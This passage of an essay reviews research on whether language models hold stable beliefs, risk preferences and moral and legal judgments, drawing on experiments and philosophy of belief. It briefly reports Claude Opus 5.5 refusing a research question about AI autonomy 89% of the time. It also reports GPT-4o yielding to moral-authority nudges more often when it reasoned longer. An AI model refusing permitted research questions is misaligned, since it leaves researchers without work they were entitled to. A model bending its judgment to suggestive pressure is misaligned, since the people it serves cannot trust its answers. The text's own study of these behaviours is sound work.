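OpenAI's full-size models became more consistent as their answers approached the expected value, which suggests that they were calculating it. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues propose that newer models increasingly work out the expected value and base their answers on it. The expected value is 10 whether the prompt mentions a "50% chance" or "5 in 10 times", and whichever option comes first, so a model that calculates it each time will give compatible answers without any stored attitude to risk.

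As one would expect, the early models were closer to neutral when prompted to explain their thinking before answering than when they gave only an answer. They were also closer to neutral when they considered all eleven sure amounts together. Both conditions make it easier to calculate and compare.

The researchers also tested four current models at their default reasoning settings. The table's scores are spreads in tokens, so lower means steadier. The first column gives a standard deviation, and the others give the largest difference between versions of the prompt, excluding the most variable fifth of the rewordings.

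| Model | Repeated runs | Rewordings | Order of options | Amounts together or separately | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 |

Mikaelson and colleagues describe Claude Opus 5 as much more stable than the others, but by these scores it was the least stable of the four.

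Realistic scenarios also made Claude Opus 5 more cautious in nine of 13 cases. In one scenario, an AI system could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review for certain, or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. Opus 5 noted that the gamble averaged 45 but chose the 14, writing that it didn't value independent decision-making for its own sake. Such regular caution looks like a disposition from training, even though the exact point at which the model switched between the gamble and the sure option varied. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer so often that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. On the question about independent decisions, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did.

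A model's choices can also be stable without following the expected value. In some scenarios, a low outcome would close a bridge or cause a bank to be seized. Models avoided that risk, and changes to the prompt moved their switching point by at most 0.06 on a scale from the worst outcome to the best. When a low outcome only meant less of something, such as fewer trips, the switching point moved by 0.15 to 0.24. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model applies one clear rule in the first kind of scenario but decides each time in the second whether to maximize or be careful. However, in some scenarios most of the movement came from adding a sentence that told the model to maximize the quantity, which changes the question.

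Better arithmetic can't explain the trend across generations, because older models could do the calculation too. Two other models reviewed 13,538 replies that went against the expected value. Every model except GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.6 had stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies, and the stated value was rarely wrong. But several older models more often chose based on the scenario rather than the numbers. Among replies that followed the expected value, the share that ignored the scenario altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. If the written explanations reflect how the models chose, the main change in the newer models is that they usually act on the expected value they calculate.

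That habit does not always hold. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral about gambles worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average payoff for certainty. For example, it would accept a guaranteed payment of roughly $9.2 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. The prompt stated the expected value, so a model that maximized it would have required $10 million. Perhaps the model had learned how people treat large sums.

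Two other studies suggest that models have some settled preferences. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, inferred attitudes to risk from choices that models made in a single token, with no written reasoning. The models were coherent about the economic content of the choices but also reacted to irrelevant features. Answering in a single token doesn't rule out calculation, since a model may be able to average two payoffs in one pass. Choices between tasks are a better test, because no formula determines which task a model should prefer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between tasks and then carry them out. They found stable preferences, including an aversion to tedious work, and the preferences of more capable models were more coherent.

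### One belief behind sixteen answers

In the token game, the prompt supplies every number the model needs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied questions that require a model to weigh evidence. Models had to judge whether each of 500 people profiled from a US health survey had chronic kidney disease, and whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf. They also had to forecast the results of social science experiments.

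Nine models answered 16 prompts about each case. In three prompts they estimated how likely the disease was, and in one they decided whether to screen the patient. The other 12 attached conditions to that decision, in three forms that should lead to the same choice. For example, one prompt's instruction was to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another, a missed case counted as four times as bad as an unnecessary screening. A third described a bet that gained 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet gains 4*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above 20%.

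Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. They modelled the probability *P*<sub>j</sub> that the model says yes to decision *j* as

log(*P*<sub>j</sub> / (1 − *P*<sub>j</sub>)) = α<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> log(*z* / (1 − *z*)),

where β<sub>j</sub> is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The values of α<sub>j</sub> and β<sub>j</sub> belong to the prompt and stay the same for every patient, while *z* belongs to the patient and stays the same for every prompt.

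To test this, they estimated *z* for new patients from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then estimated *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second number to represent the model's belief made no noticeable difference. Weaker models were harder to predict and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent threshold.

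A model is very unlikely to have stored a belief about one anonymous patient in a survey, so it must have formed the belief from the patient's profile and what it had learned about kidney disease. A capable model formed much the same belief each time. The prompts told the models to reason before answering, so this result doesn't show whether they formed the belief while reading the profile or while writing out their reasoning.

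Smolin and Wilder's branching test gets closer to that question. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about a case, then gave five probability estimates after each piece. The researchers repeated this for 30 cases in each of the three domains and calculated

intraclass correlation = (variance due to which piece of reasoning came first) / (total variance of the estimates for one case).

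The result was typically about 0.5, so around half of the variation in a model's estimates for the same case depended on which reasoning it happened to write.

That is a share of the variation within one case, which may itself be small. If a model's estimates for one patient had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the part that depended on the reasoning would have a standard deviation of only 2.8. The reasoning may also have ended in a verdict such as "fairly unlikely". Estimates that followed the same reasoning would then agree because they all restated that verdict as a number.

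In another test, the models answered all 16 prompts after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Probability answers generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different pieces, and the same was true when decisions were used to predict probability answers. Predictions across different pieces were still usually better than chance.

Philosophers disagree about whether a belief of this kind belongs to the trained model or to a single run, meaning the model plus the text in its context. Smolin and Wilder expect the most useful description to be somewhere in between. Every run draws on the same knowledge of risk factors, which is why beliefs carry over from one piece of reasoning to another, and each run then adds its own conclusion. Suppose two runs put the same patient's risk at 10% and 25%. The trained model has given incompatible estimates,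 but neither run has revised its estimate. The runs are like two doctors from the same medical school who disagree. At the level of the run, the construction account is right about the part of the belief that depends on the reasoning, because that part didn't exist until the run produced it.

### Moral and legal judgment

Moral questions often have no agreed answer to recall or calculate, so we might expect reasoning to change a model's verdicts on them more than on factual questions. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, three times with thinking on and three times with it off, and compared the majority verdicts. The models also had to name the ethical framework behind each answer, such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences.

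| Model | Average thinking tokens | Verdict changed | Named framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Thinking changed the stated justification more often than the verdict, which suggests that most verdicts were available without it. Some may have been memorized, since many of the scenarios resemble textbook cases such as the runaway trolley. Some of the change is probably due to chance, because even within one mode, a model's three verdicts differed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and the frameworks it named differed on up to 22.

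The models had little room to become more consistent. They gave the same verdict to at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases with thinking on or off, and Claude and DeepSeek dropped from ten to nine with thinking on. Madur also varied details such as the nationality or religion of the people involved. DeepSeek's verdict depended on such details in three of ten scenarios with thinking off and one with thinking on. The number fell from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5. These improvements rest on only one or two scenarios per model.

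Reasoning can also make moral answers less stable. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), GPT-4o complied with nudges that appealed to moral authority about 10% of the time at baseline. This rose to 32% when it reasoned in a sentence or two and 56% when it could reason at any length. Longer reasoning apparently gave the model more opportunity to build a case from the prompt's suggestion.

Stable moral reasoning may mostly reflect a model's habitual style. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' explanations of six dilemmas by stage of moral development. The averages ranged only from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, whereas people usually reason at different stages about different dilemmas. The models may have justified every verdict in the same stock way, which would make their explanations consistent regardless of how they judged each case.

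*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) is the study closest to the casino experiment. The researchers gave five families of small models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to tell other people about a health condition. In one version, the model simply chose an action, and the researchers used its choices to infer which values it preferred. In the other, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it cared about most. The value rankings from the two versions were only weakly correlated. Rankings based on different numbers of arguments also often disagreed, although those from 10 and 20 arguments were closer to each other.

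As with choosing and pricing bets, this could mean that the models had no single ranking to report. But the researchers inferred the two rankings by different methods, which alone would weaken the correlation. Some models' rankings also varied between repeated long answers to the same dilemmas, which limits how closely they could match any other ranking.

Reasoning can construct incompatible answers from the same material, most clearly on legal questions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarized the facts and the best arguments for both sides of 500 US appeals court cases in which one judge had dissented. They asked three models to think step by step and decide which side should win, repeating each question 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini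 1.5 on 50.4%. The reasoning model o1, whose temperature was fixed at 1, did so on 14 of the 50 questions it answered.

These percentages overstate how often two answers would conflict, because one differing answer in 20 was enough to count. A model that picks the less likely side 5% of the time has a 64% chance of picking it at least once in 20 runs.

A legal expert then compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair differed in the weight given to the arguments. In one free-speech case, the outcome depended on whether a restriction on commercial activity went further than necessary. All three models sometimes answered that it did and sometimes that it didn't. The models had stored the legal test, and each answer applied it competently, but nothing they had stored determined how strict the test should be. Zaller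 and Feldman's teacher similarly gave a good reason for each of two incompatible opinions.

### Stored methods and stored priorities

A defender of the bottleneck account can reply that applying a stable procedure to stable premises is a stored competence. A model that calculates expected values learned the method in training, and the prompt supplies the same numbers each time. By Millière and Rathkopf's definition, the model is competent even if it fails when it has no room to calculate. The early OpenAI models fit this description, since writing out their reasoning moved their answers closer to the expected value.

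This reply is convincing about the ability, but even on this account the answer wasn't stored. It also leaves out that, in both the gambles and the court cases, a model needs a settled priority among considerations as well as a method. Older models could calculate an expected value and usually got it right, yet the story in the prompt could still override it. The models that judged the court cases had learned the law but weighed it differently from run to run. If training hasn't fixed the priority, each chain of thought has to set it again.

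Experiments could distinguish the two. In the token game, researchers could insert a false step, such as "0.5 × 20 = 6", into the model's reasoning and then offer it a sure 8 tokens. A model that takes the 8 is relying on the written calculation, while one that still gambles is getting its answer another way. In the court cases, researchers could state in the prompt how strictly to apply the legal test. If 20 runs then agreed, the contradictions would have come from the missing priority.

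## Does an answer that must be worked out count as something the model already believed?

Someone who has never considered whether 17 × 24 is 408 can find out in a few seconds. Twenty seventeens make 340, four more make 68, and the total is 408. They now believe it, but it is harder to say whether they believed it before doing the calculation, when they already knew everything they needed to work it out.

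The philosopher Robert Audi's 1994 distinction between dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe fits this case. A dispositional belief is one that people hold even when they aren't thinking about it, such as a belief about their own address. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief that they don't hold yet. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, uses the number 112 as an example. A number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3, and the digits of 112 add up to 4. Anyone who knows the rule can quickly conclude that 112 isn't divisible by 3, but Schwitzgebel thinks most people don't believe this until they have done the sum.

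But a person can believe something without storing it separately in memory. In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, Cynthia believes there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes there are fewer than 100, although she has never thought about it. She would agree at once if asked, would be surprised to learn it was false, and relies on it when she acts. She is unlikely to have stored this fact separately, along with "fewer than 101", "fewer than 102" and so on.

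The answers that models give after reasoning differ in the same way. Suppose a model can complete a Wikipedia passage with the name of the bassist Bobby Paterson but has to reason before it can name him in reply to a question. The model is like a person struggling to remember a name, so if models have beliefs at all, this belief is dispositional. A model choosing between a sure 9 tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing is more like the person multiplying 17 by 24. It has a method but no stored answer, so until it does the calculation, it is at most disposed to prefer the gamble.

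The river comparison is harder to classify. A person who remembers that the Danube is 2,850 kilometres long and the Rhine 1,230 would pass all of Cynthia's tests for believing that the Danube is longer. A model that, with thinking off, answers "yes" to both river questions fails them, because it agrees just as readily that the Rhine is longer.

### From more computation to prior belief

Someone could still argue that the model believed the right answer all along:

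1. Competence is the capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions.
2. Having to answer immediately is a departure from ideal conditions.
3. With thinking on, the model answers correctly and stops contradicting itself, although its parameters are the same and it has received no new information.
4. The model was therefore competent already, and its earlier contradictions were performance errors.
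5. If a model is competent to answer a question correctly, it already believes the answer.
6. The model therefore already believed the answers that it gives after thinking.

Millière and Rathkopf defend something close to the first four steps but don't take the fifth, which infers a belief from an ability. That step leads to absurd results. With unlimited time and paper, anyone who can divide could find the prime factors of a 600-digit number, so the fifth step implies that they already believe those are its factors. It also implies that people who have learned the axioms of a theory believe all of its theorems.

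Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Schwitzgebel points out that it gets worse for anyone with conflicting beliefs. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a person who had stored just one would arguably believe everything. Language models are especially exposed to this objection because they learn from text that contradicts itself on many subjects.

An obvious repair is to count only the consequences that follow by obvious steps. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show why this doesn't work if a thinker has a single set of beliefs. Suppose that whenever one statement obviously follows from another, the thinker must be at least as confident in the conclusion as in the premise. If *q*(*A*) is the thinker's confidence in statement *A*, then a chain of obvious steps from *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>n</sub> requires

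*q*(*A*<sub>1</sub>) ≤ *q*(*A*<sub>2</sub>) ≤ … ≤ *q*(*A*<sub>n</sub>).

The thinker must therefore be at least as confident in the last statement as in the first, however long the chain is. Many difficult proofs consist entirely of easy steps, so a rule that seemed to require people only to see that 340 + 68 is 408 also requires them to see the conclusions of those proofs.

### Limits on inference and access

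Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) argues that because time and memory are limited, a rational believer has to make some of the useful inferences that are feasible for them, but doesn't have to know everything their beliefs imply. A truth table for *n* independent statements has 2<sup>n</sup> lines, so using one to check 138 such beliefs for contradictions would take 2<sup>138</sup> lines. Cherniak points out that a machine that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would still need more than 20 billion years.

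What a language model can feasibly work out depends on its token limit. A model that may write 64,000 tokens can reach conclusions that it can't reach in 1,000. It makes sense to say that raising the limit increases the model's competence, but less sense to say that it adds to the model's beliefs. If a model believed everything it could feasibly work out, a higher limit would give it new beliefs about the products of numbers it had never multiplied, before it had written a word.

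Robert Stalnaker's response instead concerns access to information. In *Inquiry* (1984), he treats believing something as ruling out ways the world might be. On this view, everyone trivially believes that 17 × 24 is 408, because it is true however the world might be and so believing it rules out nothing. But people can lack information about what the symbols mean, or access to information they have. Stalnaker suggests that a person's beliefs may divide into several parts, each internally coherent and guiding different actions, with no single picture of the world behind them all.

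Elga and Rayo had already developed this idea in *Fragmentation and information access* (2019). In their example, Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows her, he immediately replies that she lives in 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. GPT-5 could similarly recall many of Calderon and colleagues' facts in one direction but not the other.

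Elga and Rayo represent such a person with an access table, which lists the information available in each kind of situation. A table for the river model might look like this:

| Situation | Information the model can use |
|---|---|
| Someone asks for the length of either river | The Danube is about 2,850 km long and the Rhine about 1,230 |
| Someone asks which is longer, thinking off | Nothing that favours either river |
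| Someone asks which is longer, thinking on | The Danube is longer |

Elga and Rayo suggest that a belief is worth ascribing when the whole table predicts enough of what people would expect from someone who held it. They reject the rule that a model believes something whenever the information appears in at least one row. At least one row of the river model's table contains the information that the Danube is longer, but the model shows only part of the expected pattern. An earlier paper by Schwitzgebel, *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, describes "in-between" cases, in which it is not quite right to say either that someone has a belief or that they lack it. The river model, with its two modes, seems to be one of these.

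If every wording of a question needed its own row, an access table would list the model's answers without explaining them, so Elga and Rayo want rows broad enough to describe those answers systematically. Two rows are enough for a model that recalls facts forwards but not backwards. Access tables are less useful for a model whose answer changes unpredictably with each paraphrase, because no short table fits it.

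The other limitation is that an access table doesn't show whether anything was stored. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy from the logician Rohit Parikh, in which book buyers want fast delivery and don't care whether the seller had a copy in the warehouse or printed one on demand. Likewise, someone predicting a model's answers needn't care whether an answer was stored or worked out when asked, but the bottleneck and construction accounts differ on this point.

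In their later paper, Elga and Rayo also describe how thinking could lead to a new conclusion without new evidence. In their example, Moriarty's associate offers Watson a £5 bet that pays £100 if a complicated sentence about sun and wind is true. The sentence is a disguised contradiction, but Watson doesn't see this at first. He looks at one small part and notices that this part is true exactly when the weather is sunny. He does the same with the other parts until he has noticed enough to see that the whole sentence can't be true. Each observation was obvious once he attended to it, but he had never had all of them available at once.

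A chain of thought that works through a logic puzzle looks much like Watson's reasoning. Watson was competent in logic from the start, because he could see each obvious step when he looked at it. But since he was considering the bet, it would be strange to say he already believed the sentence was false. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* separates the idea that beliefs are divided from the idea that people are limited in how they process what they represent. Jack's trouble with his neighbour's name fits the first idea better, and multiplying 17 by 24 fits the second.

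### Where a model's competence lies

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) associate a model's competence with the probabilities it gives to strings of words, and its performance with how it responds to prompts. For example, a researcher can directly compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. If the model could report its own probabilities perfectly, both methods would give the same result.

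They tested six models, including versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on predicting words, choosing plausible words (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview) and judging grammar. The direct probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The less a question resembled ordinary next-word prediction, the less closely the model's response matched its direct probabilities. Models that scored above chance on grammar did better when they were shown both versions of a sentence together than when they judged each one alone. Most tests for contradictions ask each question in a separate conversation, so the model doesn't have that help.

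Hu and Levy's proposal works well for grammar because most published text is grammatical, so likely strings are usually grammatical too. It works less well for facts because a popular misconception can be more likely to appear in text than the truth. A model that gives the misconception a high probability has learned something about what people write, but not necessarily about the world.

The proposal also leaves open which probabilities matter. Let *c* be a chain of thought that the model might write. Its chance of ending with 408 when it reasons first is

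*P*(408 after reasoning) = Σ<sub>c</sub> *P*(*c* | question) × *P*(408 | question, *c*).

A model might give 408 a probability of 5% as an immediate answer and 95% after reasoning. Both figures are string probabilities from the same parameters, so treating string probabilities as the measure of competence doesn't settle whether the model had the answer before it wrote anything. Hu and Levy are considering isolated sentences, but they allow that a written reasoning trace can correct a model's errors.

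Millière and Rathkopf instead judge competence by the mechanism that produces the answers. In their view, a model that had memorized a huge table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle a new sum, but a model that had learned a general method would be, even if the method were unlike any that people use. By that standard, a model could store "17 × 24 = 408" without being competent at multiplication, and a competent model need not have stored it. Evidence that reasoning reveals competence therefore isn't evidence against the construction account.

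A working mechanism can also fail to produce the right answer because of what Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary factors. These include unrelated demands, too little computation, and interference from another mechanism. Similarly, a bilingual child may struggle with a vocabulary test because words from the other language come to mind.

Researchers trained small networks to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The networks still got new sums wrong after forming a general method, because answers they had memorized earlier interfered with it. Further training eventually removed the memorized answers. If something similar happens in large models, letting them write more might not help, because the interference could affect every token.

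### More time, or pencil and paper?

The linguist Roni Katzir, whom Hu and Levy quote, argues that the distinction between competence and performance doesn't apply to language models. People who stumble over a sentence often recover with more time, but for a language model "further time and resources are of no use". Hu and Levy think this is because the same parameters and the same text always give the same probabilities. Waiting alone therefore doesn't help a model, but a chain of thought changes the text, which changes the probabilities.

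Millière and Rathkopf compare the effect to a student using pen and paper to solve a problem they can't solve in their head, and treat this as the removal of a limit on processing. Extra time would let the student continue searching their memory, but paper also preserves intermediate results that they would otherwise lose.

The filler experiments come close to separating the effect of extra computation from the effect of writing down intermediate results, because filler provides only the computation. Repeating "Let me think." recovered most of Gemini-2.5-Flash's gain from reasoning on factual questions, so much of the help with recall seems to come from extra computation. The proofs about blank tokens imply that filler can't replace the written steps in a long calculation where each step depends on the last, so there the model needs the chain of thought to record intermediate results.

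In a chain of thought, the model does every step itself, without the kind of outside help that a calculator provides. A dispute over letter puzzles, described by Millière and Rathkopf, illustrates the difference such help makes. In these puzzles, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ. Language models did well with the ordinary alphabet but worse when researchers rearranged it. Some researchers concluded that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the rearranged version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which models did badly unless they could run a computer program. If a program does the counting, a correct answer is evidence that the model understood the analogy, but not that it can count.

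It is therefore reasonable to count what a model can do with a chain of thought as part of its competence. Belief is different, because someone who takes a minute to remember a name has the belief the whole time, but if they need paper to multiply 3,487 by 629, they don't believe anything about the product until they finish.

### Whether models have to be coherent

Contradictions count against a belief only if beliefs are supposed to be coherent. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether that requirement applies to language models. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but the standards of rationality don't apply to a toaster.

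Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a language model has beliefs depends on how it was trained. A belief, unlike something imagined, is defective if it is false. In a model trained only to predict text, the function of the internal states is to match the text, even if they happen to represent the world accurately. Since the text contains contradictions, matching it well may require contradictory outputs. They conclude that such a model has no beliefs in the proper sense and need not be coherent. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change the function of these states, so that they can be beliefs that ought to be coherent.

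Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, are wary of inferring too much from a system's training objective. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, not humans with true beliefs, yet people track the truth in many areas because it is useful. A model could likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this and still deny that a state that tracks the truth is a belief, because they are asking what the state is for. How the state works seems more important for explaining a model's contradictions.

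Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a statement. They ask "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, *as*(*p*), and all the ways of disagreeing, *ds*(*p*). The strength of belief, or credence, is

*cr*(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*)).

Suppose the river model gives a 60% probability to agreement, 20% to disagreement and 20% to other replies, whichever river comes first. Its credence is then 0.75 that the Danube is longer and 0.75 that the Rhine is longer. These should add up to 1, ignoring the possibility that the rivers are equally long.

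One argument against such credences is that others would be more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be. The Brier score adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are more accurate. Whichever river is longer, the model scores 0.25² + 0.75², or 0.625, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.5. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any credences that break the rules of probability, there are credences that follow them and are more accurate in every possible case.

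This measure is based on the model's first response to a question, before any reasoning. In Hu and Levy's terms, it measures performance on a prompt. The river model might have a credence of 0.75 in both statements by this measure and still answer both questions correctly after reasoning. Hofweber and colleagues say they measure "revealed belief", so the model may have stored something better even if its measured credence is low or incoherent.

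They add that a contradiction is hard to interpret even in a model with truthfulness training. The model may be failing to be rational, or it may be reproducing inconsistent text from its earlier training. To tell which, researchers would have to train a model on text whose coherence they control. The group's related experiments with partly synthetic text of this kind suggested that the model's probabilities followed the amount of incoherence in its training data. If so, some contradictions reflect exactly what a model learned, and there may be no single stored answer for reasoning to recover.

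### Coherence inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein apply the requirement of coherence to a model's internal representations instead of its answers. They propose that a representation is more like a belief the better it meets four conditions. It should be accurate on settled questions, be coherent, and work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output.

Coherence here covers more than avoiding direct contradictions. A probe that finds strong belief in "the cup is to the right of the dog" should also find equally strong belief in "the dog is to the left of the cup". The same method should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Herrmann and Levinstein argue that without this coherence, an interpreter couldn't treat the model as having roughly one view of the world.

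Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier experiments show how easily a probe can miss this. Other researchers had trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, with accuracy above 80% on common facts, but none of the statements contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on negations. The probes were evidently detecting something that matched truth only on the original statements.

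Coherence alone isn't enough either, because many properties other than truth are coherent. If most Westerners believe a claim, they will mostly disbelieve its opposite, so a probe that detected what most Westerners believe would pass many tests of coherence. Requiring accuracy helps exclude some of these alternatives, and requiring that the model use the representation excludes others.

On this approach, two contradictory answers are only indirect evidence about belief, because the river model could represent the Danube as longer under both wordings and still answer "yes" to both. If the representation changed with the wording, we would have little reason to say that the model believed either claim. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, makes a related point about people. Researchers observe someone complaining about their change after miscounting it, or making a stupid move in chess, but how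 confident the person was in each logical truth is a matter of theory.

### Belief stability and its test

Whether a belief holds up next to a model's other commitments may depend on more than how strongly the model holds it. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure this directly. They use a probe to sort statements into those the model believes, those it disbelieves and those on which it has no view. For each belief *P*, they then take every other statement *x* that the model doesn't disbelieve and probe the sentence "Given *x*, *P*." The stability of *P* is

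γ(*P*) = (number of statements *x* for which *P* stays above the belief threshold) / (number of all such statements *x*).

The threshold is the lowest probability of truth that the probe gives to any statement it classifies as a belief. If there are 1,000 other statements that a model doesn't disbelieve, and the probability of *P* stays above the threshold for 880 of them, the stability of *P* is 0.88.

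Dies and colleagues tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. In the typical model, average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. Belief strength alone predicted less than half of the variation in stability. Different models tended to have trouble with the same statements, which suggests that the scores aren't just noise, although the models might share a difficulty with the wording.

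They then tested whether a model's less stable beliefs change more easily when a user disagrees. They paired statements that the model believed about equally strongly but with different stability, and asked it whether each was true or false. A user then challenged each answer three times, and after each challenge they measured how much the probability of the model's original answer had changed. On average, it changed more for the less stable statement in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

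The effect was small and often uncertain. The typical difference was between 1 and 3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations. The interval was entirely positive in 11 and entirely negative in one. The measure also included movement in either direction, so a model that became more confident after a challenge scored the same as one that lost as much confidence. The result links stability to how much a model's confidence fluctuates, but not specifically to whether the model changes its answer.

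The measure is also insensitive to contradictions. Dies and colleagues introduce it with the example of a model that believes Oslo is in Norway but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. But the measure gives every other statement equal weight, so if there are 1,000 of them, the one about Sweden can lower the score by only 0.001. Most of the rest have nothing to do with Oslo, and some are about cities that don't exist. When a belief drops below the threshold next to an unrelated statement, the model may just be sensitive to irrelevant text. Giving more weight to statements that conflict with the belief would make the measure fit its purpose better. Applying the measure with thinking on and off would show whether reasoning makes beliefs more stable or only changes the answers.

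### When contradictions survive more computation

If a model answers a long list of linked questions correctly once it is allowed to think, it must have the ability to do so, barring hints or luck. If it still contradicts itself, it may lack the ability, or something that thinking doesn't fix may be keeping it from using that ability. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash contradicted itself about the Ajay River and the Salar de Arizaro even though it had all the geographical information it needed.

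Some invented probabilities illustrate the asymmetry. Suppose that, with thinking on, a competent model has a 50% chance of giving compatible and correct answers to the whole list, and a model without the competence has a 2% chance. The competent model's chance is only 50% because other obstacles often remain. If competence and its absence are equally likely beforehand, success raises the probability of competence to about 96%, while failure raises the probability of its absence to only about 66%.

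Failure becomes more informative as researchers remove other obstacles to success. Millière and Rathkopf describe a comparison in which people outperformed language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had received no preparation. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. If the models had still failed after similar changes to the examples, wording and answer format, few explanations other than missing competence would have remained. In the invented example, if these changes cut a competent model's chance of failure from 50% to 10%, a failure would raise the probability of missing competence to about 91%.

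Researchers can also test the parts of a task separately. If the model contradicts itself about which river is longer even when the prompt states both lengths, the cause can't be a failure to recall them. If it compares plain numbers correctly but makes mistakes with river lengths, the problem lies in retrieving the lengths or using them in the comparison.

A rival explanation that predicts the errors would be even more convincing. A model that had only memorized comparisons should do well on pairs that often appear together in its training text and no better than chance on new ones. A model that always says "yes" should be wrong exactly when the right answer is "no". If an explanation of this kind accounts for nearly all of a model's answers, including those it gives after long reasoning, a hidden competence would explain little more.

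Further training can help show whether a model lacks the facts or the ability to use them. Practice at comparing other rivers can't teach a model how long the Danube is. If its answers about the Danube and the Rhine become correct and consistent after such practice, it had probably stored the lengths already and learned to use them. If they improve only after it trains on text that gives the two lengths, it probably lacked the facts.
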